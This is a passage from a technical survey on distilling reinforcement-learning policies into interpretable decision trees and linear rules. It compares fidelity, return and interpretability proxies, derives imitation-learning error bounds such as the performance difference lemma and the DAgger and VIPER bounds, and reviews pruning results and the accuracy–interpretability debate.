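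Even on the teacher's own states, fidelity and return can rank students in opposite orders. For one LunarLander teacher, Qian and colleagues' tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0 per cent of states and their logistic regression in 73.0 per cent, but the tree earned 45.6 per cent of the teacher's return and the regression 198.4 per cent. For this reason, they treat return as the main measure of performance and fidelity as a secondary check. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) similarly reports a logistic regression with 82.9 per cent agreement but a low return in Ms. Pac-Man, and a tree with 54.7 per cent agreement that earned a higher return than its teacher in Road Runner.

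### Counting nodes and parameters

Interpretability is harder to define than return or fidelity. Researchers usually measure it by size, meaning the number of nodes in a tree or of adjustable numbers (parameters) in a formula or network. Such counts depend on what the researchers include. Dahlin and colleagues count two numbers for each test in a hard tree, one for the measurement and one for the threshold, and leave out the actions at the leaves. For a soft tree, they count the weights in every test and the action probabilities at every leaf. On MountainCar, their hard tree of depth 7 had 330 parameters and their soft tree of depth 5 had 190, against 1,419 for the network. The soft tree has fewer parameters than the hard tree, but each of its tests is a weighted sum, as in an oblique tree, so the count makes it seem more interpretable than it is.

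A node count also doesn't separate how hard it is to work out a single action by hand from how hard it is to read the whole model. Kohler and colleagues take this distinction from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who treated the two as parts of simulatability. In a tree with 63 tests, arranged so that every path has six, a person makes six comparisons to find the action for one state but has to read all 63 tests to know everything the tree might do. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* covers both tasks when it argues that an interpretable policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, and that being explicit is not sufficient.

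### Inference time and program size

Kohler and colleagues propose measuring how hard it is to work out a policy's action by timing how long a computer takes to produce one. They measure how hard the whole policy is to read by the size of its program in bytes. Neither measure needs human volunteers, so the team could apply both to thousands of policies.

The measurements make sense only if every policy is written in the same way. A policy in a standard software library usually runs through a single command such as "predict", which may hide ten operations or ten thousand, and the library may carry out many of them at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy: they rewrite it as plain Python code that performs one operation after another, with every number written out. Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar. Unfolded, it computes three sums, one per action, the first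 of which is

0.969 · position − 30.830 · velocity + 0.575

and then compares them to find the largest. A reader can now see that each action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

They checked whether unfolding was necessary by measuring policies with and without it on the same processors. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same run time and size, even when they had very different numbers of parameters. This conflicts with earlier research in which people found some sizes of tree easier to interpret than others. After unfolding, the measurements varied with policy complexity.

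Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by inference time, but a network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. A calculation for the cart-pole shows how this can happen. The tree with 63 tests needs only six comparisons per action, but its program must contain all 63 tests and 64 actions. A network with two hidden layers of four units is slower, at 40 multiplications per action, but its program is shorter, at little more than ten weighted sums.

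Kohler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results to find which features of a task predict how interpretable its good policies will be. The number of measurements in the state was the most important predictor for both proxies, with an importance of about 81 for inference time and 36 for program size, on a scale where all the features sum to 100. Tasks with many measurements tend to need policies that are slow to simulate and long to read.

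Inference time and program size are imperfect proxies for human effort. A processor multiplies about as easily as it compares, but most people can see at once that 0.03 is less than 0.05 and would need paper to multiply 0.03 by 22.592. Inference time therefore probably understates how much easier trees are for people. Program size may also be biased against trees, because Python code indents each nested test further and the spaces count as bytes. Neither proxy accounts for whether the policy's inputs mean anything to a reader. Qian and colleagues' Atari students work from 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A reader can quickly check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, the first test in one of their trees, but learns nothing about the game from it.

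Someone who simulates a policy through a whole episode has to work out hundreds of actions, so Kohler and colleagues repeated their analysis with inference time summed over the episode. Their overall findings were the same, but they point out that in some tasks the length of an episode depends on the policy. A bad policy that takes longer to finish would then count as less interpretable, while a bad policy on the cart-pole would count as more interpretable because its episodes are short.

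### Verification time

Another proxy is the time a computer needs to prove something about the policy. Barceló and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), and Kohler and colleagues tested how well it matches their own. A query specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a solver looks for a state in the first range where the policy chooses an action in the second. For a lunar lander, the solver might check whether the policy ever thrusts towards the ground when the lander is already low. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the policy is safe in that respect.

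Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each task and timed the solver on those it proved no state could satisfy. Verification time increased steeply as networks became slower to run and longer to write out. They say this corroborates Barceló and colleagues' claim that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters, and that it supports their own two proxies.

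The support is limited because a network with more parameters is bound to also be slower and longer, so the three measures would rise together even if none had much to do with human understanding. The verification test covered only neural networks, because trees need different software, so it provides no evidence on whether trees are easier to verify. Random queries may be easier or harder than the ones a safety engineer would ask, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem.

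### User studies

Researchers can measure simulatability directly by giving people a policy and a state and asking which action the policy would take. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 15 participants and three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a neural network. They timed participants on five states per policy, then asked them to rate each policy's usability and interpretability. Participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and they rated the tree and the list higher.

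This result fits the inference-time proxy, but the network was unusual. Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to binary values and removed its non-linear functions to spare the participants frustration. Without those functions, a network's layers are equivalent to a single set of weighted sums, so the participants were comparing trees and lists with a linear policy written in a roundabout way. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The gap between trees and real networks is therefore probably larger than the study measured.

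*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested how well people could follow prediction models, rather than policies, by hand. People could follow decision trees and logistic regressions, and did best with trees. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. This gives some support for measuring interpretability by counting operations, as inference time roughly does. But the participants saw no trees or regressions of that size, so they may have struggled because the models were networks, not because of the number of operations.

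*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest study of policies, which recruited 231 participants online. Participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next, choosing from five options. They did this for four clips without help, then for four with a description of the car's policy. Each person received the description in one of four formats: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, text, or simplified text with indented lines.

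Participants made the best predictions with the tree. In a regression analysis, they gave about 1.1 more correct answers out of four with the tree than with the text, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. They still rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and found the program the hardest format to use. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program.

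These results are a problem for proxies that work on program code. A tree and the same tree written as if-else statements involve identical comparisons, and unfolding turns one into the other, so they would have the same inference time and size. Yet participants found them quite different, and one participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. The proxies may still rank policies correctly when the format and readers stay the same, but Tambwekar and colleagues didn't vary policy size, so their results don't show whether this is true.

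Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out a Ms. Pac-Man tree's action in four states, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust ratings. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* used the same design with 30 participants. Each study tested only one tree and no other kind of policy, so neither can show whether a smaller or faster policy is easier to simulate. Qian and colleagues also print the tree cut to three levels but report fidelity and return for the full tree. Their four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first. The participants probably read the tree in the 2025 paper, which does test features 2, 4 and 12.

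User studies thus broadly support ranking trees above networks when people have to work out a single action. There is much less evidence for program size as a measure of interpretability, because participants had to find individual actions and nobody tested whether they understood a policy as a whole. Kohler and colleagues validated their proxies by checking that they led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but did not time people on the policies they measured. It is still unknown how many microseconds a policy can take to run, or how many bytes it can occupy, before people can no longer understand it.

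## Why can a small disagreement cost a lot of reward?

Qian and colleagues' LunarLander tree agreed with its teacher more often than their logistic regression did, yet it received much less reward. This can happen because fidelity counts every disagreement equally, whereas the gap is exactly the sum of the reward lost through each disagreement, and those losses can differ enormously.

### The gap as a sum of prices

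V and Q are again the teacher's, so the difference V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) is the price of letting the student choose one action in s and then handing control back to the teacher. (When an episode has a fixed length, V and Q also depend on how many steps remain.) Lemma 2.1 in Bastani and colleagues' VIPER paper states that the gap is the sum of these prices along the student's own run:

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ E[ V(s_t) − Q(s_t, π(s_t)) ]

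Here π* is the teacher, π is the student, s_t is the state the student reaches at step t, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T, the number of steps in an episode.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let h_t be a hybrid policy in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. Then h_0 is the teacher, h_T is the student, and the gap splits into small differences:

J(h_0) − J(h_T) = Σ [ J(h_{t−1}) − J(h_t) ]

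In both h_{t−1} and h_t, the student chooses every action before step t, so the two hybrids collect the same average reward up to that point and reach each state s_t with the same probability. In h_{t−1} the teacher then takes over and collects V(s_t). In h_t the student acts once more before the teacher takes over, which yields Q(s_t, π(s_t)). The average difference is E[V(s_t) − Q(s_t, π(s_t))], and adding up these differences over all steps gives the formula. Researchers call it the performance difference lemma, and *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford.

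The loss assigned to each mistake assumes that the teacher takes over afterwards. Any further mistakes by the student have their own terms in the sum, so no loss is counted twice. In the invented cart-pole table earlier, a wrong push lost 2 points when the pole was upright and 180 when it was at 11 degrees and still tipping. A student that makes 20 wrong pushes per episode with the pole upright therefore has a gap of 40 points, while one that makes a single wrong push with the pole tipping at 11 degrees has a gap of 180.

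A term is negative where the student chooses a better action than the teacher would have, and enough such terms produce a negative gap.

### How errors compound

The formula averages over the states that the student reaches, but behaviour cloning trains the student only on the teacher's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for this situation that grows with the square of the horizon T. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the teacher's states. Then

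J(π*) − J(π) ≤ T²ε

The square comes from multiplying two bounds. The student stays on the teacher's path until it first disagrees, so the chance that it disagrees during an episode is at most Tε. After disagreeing, it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it loses all the remaining reward, which is at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε.

For a cart-pole episode of 500 steps and a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, the bound on lost reward is 250 points, or half the maximum return. At 99 per cent it is 2,500 points, which is five times the maximum return, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

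Ross and colleagues point out that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the loss does grow with T². They cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. The program has an error rate of ε when it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output. If each mistake carries forward until another happens to cancel it, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items with an error rate of 1 per cent, compared with one if the errors were independent.

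### Bounds for DAgger and VIPER

Since DAgger trains the student on states that students reach, its error is closer to the one in the formula. Let ε now be the share of the student's own states in which it disagrees with the teacher, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost in any of them. Each term of the sum is then at most u where the two disagree and zero where they agree, so

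J(π*) − J(π) ≤ uTε

In Ross and colleagues' theorem for DAgger itself, ε is the training error of the best single student on all the collected data. The bound also includes a small added constant, and for it to hold, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.

How much this bound improves on T²ε depends on u. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode lasts. With u = 5, T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 2.5 points. But Bastani and colleagues note that in cart-pole all later reward is lost once the pole falls, so u is about as large as T and the bound rises to about 250. Most wrong pushes are harmless, but u is a maximum, so one kind of fatal mistake is enough to make it large. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) summarises DAgger's advantage as linear instead of quadratic growth in imitation error.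 That is correct for the number of disagreements, but it holds for reward only if u does not grow with T.

VIPER's bound has no u. In Bastani and colleagues' Theorem 2.2, the gap is at most

Tε_w + a term that stays nearly constant

where ε_w is the training error when a disagreement in state s counts as VIPER's weight w(s) instead of 1. The cost of mistakes is now inside the error, state by state. A student that is accurate in the critical states has a small ε_w, and its bound grows only in proportion to T. DAgger's bound has the factor u even if the student never makes a mistake in a critical state.

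The theorem applies to Q-DAgger, an idealised version of VIPER that assumes a convex loss, an assumption decision trees do not meet. It also requires a number of training rounds on the order of the largest weight squared times the episode length T squared. If an episode has 200 steps and the worst mistake loses 200 points, that is more than a billion rounds, whereas Bastani and colleagues ran 80 for Pong. The theorem is still a good reason to weight the states, but its guarantee does not extend to VIPER's trees.

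### Two students in the wrong order

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a problem in which counting disagreements favours the worse student (their Theorem 2.3). In a numerical version, 19 states lie in a row, numbered from −9 to 9. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. At state −8 it can go "down" to a goal worth 30 points. State 9 is worth 29.5 points, and state −9 is a dead end worth nothing. The teacher walks left to −8, goes down and collects 30 points.

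Suppose the policy class contains only two students, "always left" and "always right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreements with the teacher | 1 | 9 |
| Fidelity on its own states | 90% | 10% |
| Price of the disagreements | 30 | 0 for eight of them, 0.5 for one |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Gap | 30 | 0.5 |

"Always left" matches the teacher until state −8, where it walks past the goal into the dead end and loses all the reward. "Always right" goes the wrong way from the start, but its first eight moves lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the goal in time. Even from state 8, the way back takes 17 steps, and 22 remain. Only the move from 8 to 9 reduces the reward, from 30 points to 29.5. In both columns, the losses from each move add up to the gap, as the formula requires.

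So fidelity can rank two students in the wrong order even when their rewards differ by almost the whole amount available. Testing on the teacher's states instead doesn't help, because "always left" agrees with the teacher in eight of the nine states where the teacher has to act, while "always right" agrees in none. The contrast is greater in a longer row. With 99 states on each side of the start and 300 steps, "always left" has a fidelity of 99 per cent and earns no reward, while "always right" has a fidelity of 1 per cent and earns 299.5.

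The theorem uses the exact reward lost by the student's action, while VIPER's weights use the reward lost by the worst action. Bastani and colleagues specify that an unavailable action, such as "down" anywhere except at −8, ends the episode. Taken literally, this means the worst action loses 30 points in every state from −8 to 8. All mistakes then have the same weight, so VIPER's weighting also prefers "always left". Excluding the unavailable actions makes the weight 30 at −8, 0.5 at 8 and zero in between, so the weighting prefers "always right". An engineer who uses VIPER should therefore check that the weights do not depend on actions no student would take.

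### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Neither student in the example can go down, so "always left" copies the teacher's approach to a move that it cannot make. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe the same failure in robotics in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole just as a person would, and then fail to insert it because the arm has no sense of touch. They call a problem misspecified when the policy class does not contain the teacher. The student then cannot avoid some mistakes, and they argue that it has to act in the environment to find out which ones lose a lot of reward.

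Small trees and linear rules are almost always misspecified, which limits how far a more optimistic result applies to them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can avoid the factor T² by training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the teacher's action. For a deterministic teacher and a student that uses the same rule at every step, the bound on lost reward grows only in proportion to T, and if the total return has a fixed ceiling, it doesn't grow with T at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not increase the share of reward lost.

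But the proof assumes that the policy class contains the teacher. When it does not, Foster and colleagues give a bound for ordinary cloning that is proportional to

T² × (error from limited data + ε_apx)

for rewards of up to 1 point per step, where ε_apx is the disagreement rate of the best student in the class. They state that this is tight in general. More recordings reduce the error from limited data and leave ε_apx as it was. They can remove the dependence on T under a stricter measure of mismatch, but that measure is infinite for a tree that gives zero probability to something the teacher does, so it offers no help with ordinary decision trees. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that a learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this amplification of errors, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only to a limited extent.

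Foster and colleagues also constructed problems where knowing the teacher's Q-values as well as its actions reduces the number of episodes needed by an arbitrarily large factor if the student acts in the environment while it learns. Adding the Q-values to a fixed recording brought no such improvement. This favours VIPER's combination of Q-values with the student's own runs. It is compatible with the gains that Li and colleagues and Dispoto and colleagues obtained from fixed recordings, because their tasks may not resemble a constructed worst case.

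### When closeness does limit the gap

With a finite set of actions, fidelity always implies some limit on the gap, though usually a weak one. For discounted rewards, Maran and colleagues quote a bound from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. If both policies are deterministic and no reward exceeds R, the gap is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × (1 − fidelity)

with fidelity measured on the teacher's states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of an episode, so this is another quadratic bound. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can collect more than 100 points, but the multiplier is 20,000. The bound is therefore informative only when fidelity is above 99.5 per cent.

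Continuous actions need a different measure, because a student whose force is always off by a thousandth never matches the teacher exactly. Maran and colleagues use D, the average distance between the two policies' actions on the teacher's states. Their Theorem 3 gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ L_Q / (1 − γ) × D

where L_Q is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the student's own Q-values can change when the state or action changes. The proof uses the performance difference lemma with the roles exchanged. The gap is also a sum along the teacher's run, in which each term is what the student would gain by taking the teacher's action once. If the two actions are a distance d apart, that gain is at most L_Q × d.

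This is what someone who measures closeness on a recording of the teacher would hope for, since halving the distance halves the possible loss. But L_Q has to be finite. The known condition that ensures this is

γ L_p (1 + L_π) < 1

L_p limits how far apart two next states can be, relative to the distance between the current state-action pairs. L_π limits how quickly the policy's action changes as the state changes. If the rewards are also smooth, with constant L_r, then L_Q is at most L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)). *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem for distilled policies under the same condition.

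Maran and colleagues themselves call the condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy's actions could hardly vary with the state. The condition is easier to meet where disturbances fade on their own. In a heated room, for instance, a small change in the heater setting changes the temperature only slightly, and the effect dies away.

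Maran and colleagues prove that the gap can exceed any fixed multiple of D even when the dynamics, rewards and policies are smooth. They illustrate the cause with a system whose state moves 15 per cent further from zero at each step until it reaches 1 or −1, with a reward proportional to the state. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach 1 and −1 after about 50 steps. A balanced pole behaves similarly, because a slight lean to either side grows unless the cart corrects it.

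For smooth systems that fail the condition, they prove a weaker bound proportional to D^α, where α must be below

−ln γ / ln( L_p (1 + L_π) )

With γ = 0.99, L_p = 1.15 and L_π = 1, this limit is about 0.012. Halving the distance between the policies would then lower the bound by less than 1 per cent.

Adding random noise to the actions can restore a useful guarantee. If both policies' actions receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the gap between the noisy policies is at most Q_max / (σ(1 − γ)) × D, where Q_max is the largest Q-value. This bound holds even if the environment is not smooth, because the noise averages the value over nearby actions and so smooths out sudden jumps. The noisy teacher may perform worse than the original, but in Maran and colleagues' tests, seven of nine teachers showed no significant drop even under heavy noise.

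In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances fade exponentially and the teacher is smooth. They proved that any smooth, deterministic student trained only on recordings of the teacher can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The recordings do not determine which of two possible systems the student is in, and a student that copies the teacher well on the recorded states will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of one of these systems, policies that applied no force or a random force ended up with smaller errors than every policy that had learned from the teacher.

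The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. An engineer who distils a network usually has a simulator, which removes this main obstacle. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that cloning avoids the problem if the states in the teacher's recordings are sufficiently spread out.

### Contacts and crashes

Many control tasks are not smooth. The floor exerts no force on a walking robot's foot when the foot is a millimetre above it, but a large force as soon as the foot presses down. A tiny difference in leg angle can therefore change the robot's next velocity abruptly. Simulators often model the floor as a very stiff spring, which makes L_p finite but too large for the bound to be useful.

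A small difference in action can sharply reduce the return if it causes a crash. In cart-pole, the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. At 11.9 degrees, the pole may still be recoverable, with hundreds of points to come, but a push slightly weaker than the teacher's can lose all of them. A small average distance between the two policies is therefore poor evidence of a small gap in return, because the average may come almost entirely from states where the pole is nearly upright.

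A decision tree's action changes abruptly at every threshold where neighbouring leaves disagree, so L_π is infinite and the condition fails no matter how smooth the environment is. A linear rule has the same problem if it only chooses between left and right, but not if it outputs a continuous force.

The performance difference lemma does not assume smoothness. Someone with a simulator and the teacher's V and Q can run the student, calculate the expected return lost by each action, V − Q, and see which states account for most of the gap. The result depends on the accuracy of the V and Q estimates, which are likely to be worst in states the teacher seldom visited during training.

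## How much reward is lost in practice, and when is none lost?

On simple control tasks, a decision tree usually earns about as much reward as its teacher. On simulated robots with several joints, it can lose half the reward, and the one tree that avoided this loss was far too large to read.

### Ten teachers and their trees

Ringer and Tokic, in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report paired results for ten tasks. They took trained networks from a public library, collected a large set of state-action pairs from each, and fitted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves to the pairs. Their manuscript is still under revision.

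| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 | 12 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 | 2 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 | 33 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 | −84 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 | 26 |
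| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 | 3,875 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 2,102 |

The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across episodes. In seven of the ten tasks, the gap is small compared with this spread. The exceptions are LunarLander, where the tree did much better than its teacher, and the two running robots, where the trees achieved 56 and 46 per cent of the teacher's return.

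The spread of returns also shows losses that the average does not. The cart-pole tree sometimes dropped the pole, which its teacher never did. The Walker2d tree earned less than half as much as its teacher on average, and its returns varied more than twice as widely, probably because the robot fell early in some episodes.

Whether these trees count as successes depends on the pass mark. Walker2d has no official one, so Ringer and Tokic set it at 1,500, which they take to mean steady walking in the right direction. Kohler and colleagues set it at 2,000, so a tree with a return of 1,815 passes by Ringer and Tokic's mark but would fail by theirs. The pendulum tree's return of −207 is just below Ringer and Tokic's mark of −200 but well above Kohler and colleagues' mark of −400.

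### Small gaps and large trees

Ringer and Tokic think their limit of 1,024 leaves is the likely reason for the losses on the two robots. The half-cheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted with VIPER is consistent with this. It lost only 4 per cent of its teacher's return, and 4,879 of its 9,757 nodes were leaves, nearly five times that limit.

But the teachers differed as well. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree scored 5,023, more than both Bastani and colleagues' tree (4,014) and that tree's teacher (4,189). Its gap is still 22 times as large, because its teacher scored 8,898. An engineer who chose the tree with the smaller gap would probably pick the worse one, though the comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of the simulator.

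The VIPER tree for HalfCheetah is larger than a typical network. If each leaf holds six forces, one for each joint, and each test holds a measurement and a threshold, the tree contains about 39,000 numbers. A standard network that takes HalfCheetah's 17 measurements as input and has two layers of 64 units would have 5,702.

### How return changes as a tree shrinks

Ringer and Tokic next shrink their trees with three methods. One lowers the maximum depth in steps. Another turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its examples have the same action. The third, decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning (DACP), runs the tree in the environment and counts how often the agent passes through each node. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes, then runs the pruned tree to check its return. Without this check, DACP would sometimes delete a node that the agent rarely reaches but needs, such as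 one that steadies a falling pole.

The pruned tree must earn at least

R_min = min( max( R_prev − Δ, Φ ), Γ )

where R_prev is the return of the tree before this cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is a floor, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and the floor is 160. The first pruned tree must earn 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn 182, and the requirement can keep falling until it reaches 160. If a cut happens to raise the return to 215, the next tree still needs only 190, because Γ caps the requirement.

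When a batch fails the check, DACP splits it in half and tries each half, and so on down to single nodes. After it runs out of candidates, it retries the nodes that failed earlier, and it stops when no more nodes can be removed. The pseudocode in the appendix takes the smaller of the first two limits, while the formula above takes the larger. Under the pseudocode's rule, the return could fall below the floor.

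On most tasks, the return held up as the tree shrank, then fell sharply below a certain size. DACP did better than the other two methods on most tasks, and on cart-pole it reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering the return. Results on the LunarLander task with continuous actions were less consistent at some steps.

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
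| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned 68 points more than the one with 116. If each average covers 100 episodes, the standard error of that difference is about 19 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10 episodes, the standard error would be about 59 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The drop of 38 points between 32 leaves and 31 is less certain in either case. An engineer might choose the 32-leaf tree because it is the only small one here above the usual pass mark of 200, but should first test it again on new episodes. The curve also suggests that it is worth pruning further after the first bad result.

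The reward lost also depends on how the tree is grown. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares two ways of distilling a heat-pump controller into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests. One trains all the tests of a full, symmetrical tree at once, so a change near the top can disrupt everything below it. The other builds the tree in stages and lets some branches grow longer than others. Given enough tests, the asymmetrical trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. The evaluation covered only 14 days, but these fell outside the two months used to train the teacher and trees.

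### Forty thousand small students

Kohler and colleagues worked with much smaller students than Ringer and Tokic's initial trees. They used 15 policy classes: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees, each at five size settings from 4 to 128 nodes, and small networks of four sizes. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems such as cart-pole, four robot control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games in which the students received object positions instead of the screen image.

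On the classic tasks, students almost always matched their teachers. On the robot tasks and Atari games, even the best distillation method produced students that fell well short of their teachers on average. These averages cover all the students, including four-node trees, so they understate how well the best student an engineer could find would perform.

DAgger beat behaviour cloning on classic control and the robot tasks. Kohler and colleagues did not run behaviour cloning on the Atari games, where DAgger with VIPER's weighting did better than plain DAgger.

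They also looked at the best student of each class. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong (20 measurements in this version) and HalfCheetah (17). But the pass mark for HalfCheetah was 3,000, about a third of the reward Ringer and Tokic's teacher got, so a student could solve the task and still have a very large gap. No student solved Seaquest (180 measurements and 18 actions) with either of the two distillation methods tested, each run five times with 100,000 samples. A larger tree or more data might have worked.

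Seaquest fits Kohler and colleagues' finding that the number of measurements is the best predictor of how readable a good policy can be. But that finding rests on only 16 tasks, with 12 different numbers of measurements among them, so the statistical model could partly have used that number to identify the task. The margin by which the teacher's return exceeded the pass mark also helped predict program size. Kohler and colleagues treat a large margin as a sign that a task is easy.

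No policy class was best on every task. Small networks tended to do best on classic control, and trees on the Atari games. Even within one group of tasks, an engineer cannot assume that the most readable class loses the most reward.

### Must a readable policy earn less?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim covers structured data with meaningful features, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict this as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

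Rudin also argues that a readable model helps people find and correct errors in their data and assumptions, which can lead to a more accurate model, as she found when she helped to predict electrical failures in New York. She objects, too, to comparing the 1984 tree method CART with a 2018 neural network, since the difference may come from decades of progress in training methods. This objection applies to the tree results above. Bastani and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues all used CART, and Ringer and Tokic used a standard software implementation of the same kind, so all three may overstate how much reward is necessarily lost by using a tree.

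Her examples are about prediction, though, where errors don't compound as they can when a policy acts. Two models whose accuracy differs by 1 per cent on a fixed data set could therefore differ much more in return when used as policies. The condition about meaningful features also matters, because positions and velocities meet it but the pixels of a game screen don't.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accepts that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Both sides can therefore agree that a four-leaf tree will often lose reward, which leaves them to dispute whether people need a model that small and how much reward a well-trained model of moderate size loses.

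#### The maze theorem

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, give a proof for one type of task. An agent moves one unit at a time towards a goal, around k rectangular obstacles, and every move costs one point. In d dimensions, they prove, some oblique tree chooses optimally in every state and has a depth of

O(log k + 2^d)

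which means that the depth grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log k + 2^d.

In two dimensions, the construction extends each edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. Ten obstacles give at most 21 lines in each direction, which cut the plane into at most 22 × 22 = 484 cells. Each cell is either entirely free or entirely blocked, so inside a free cell the agent can take its horizontal and vertical moves in any order, and some shortest route to the goal passes through one of the cell's corners.

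The tree first finds the agent's column and row by binary search, using about five tests for each. For each corner, it then adds the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's precomputed distance to the goal, and it sends the agent towards the corner with the lowest total. Each comparison uses a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, so an oblique tree can make it. The term 2^d appears because a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is 4 in the plane and 1,024 in ten dimensions.

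This disproves the claim that a simpler policy must earn less reward, if a shallow tree counts as interpretable. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues never show that it does. With ten obstacles, a person might need only about fifteen tests to find one action, but the whole tree has to cover several hundred cells.

Mistakes in a maze are also easy to correct. The map does not change and the agent has no momentum, so it can undo a wrong step by stepping back, which adds at most two moves. The result still holds if moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was. Mansour and colleagues say it is unknown how much reward an interpretable policy must give up in Go, chess and Atari games, where a good readable policy may exist that nobody has found.

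#### Linear policies for robots

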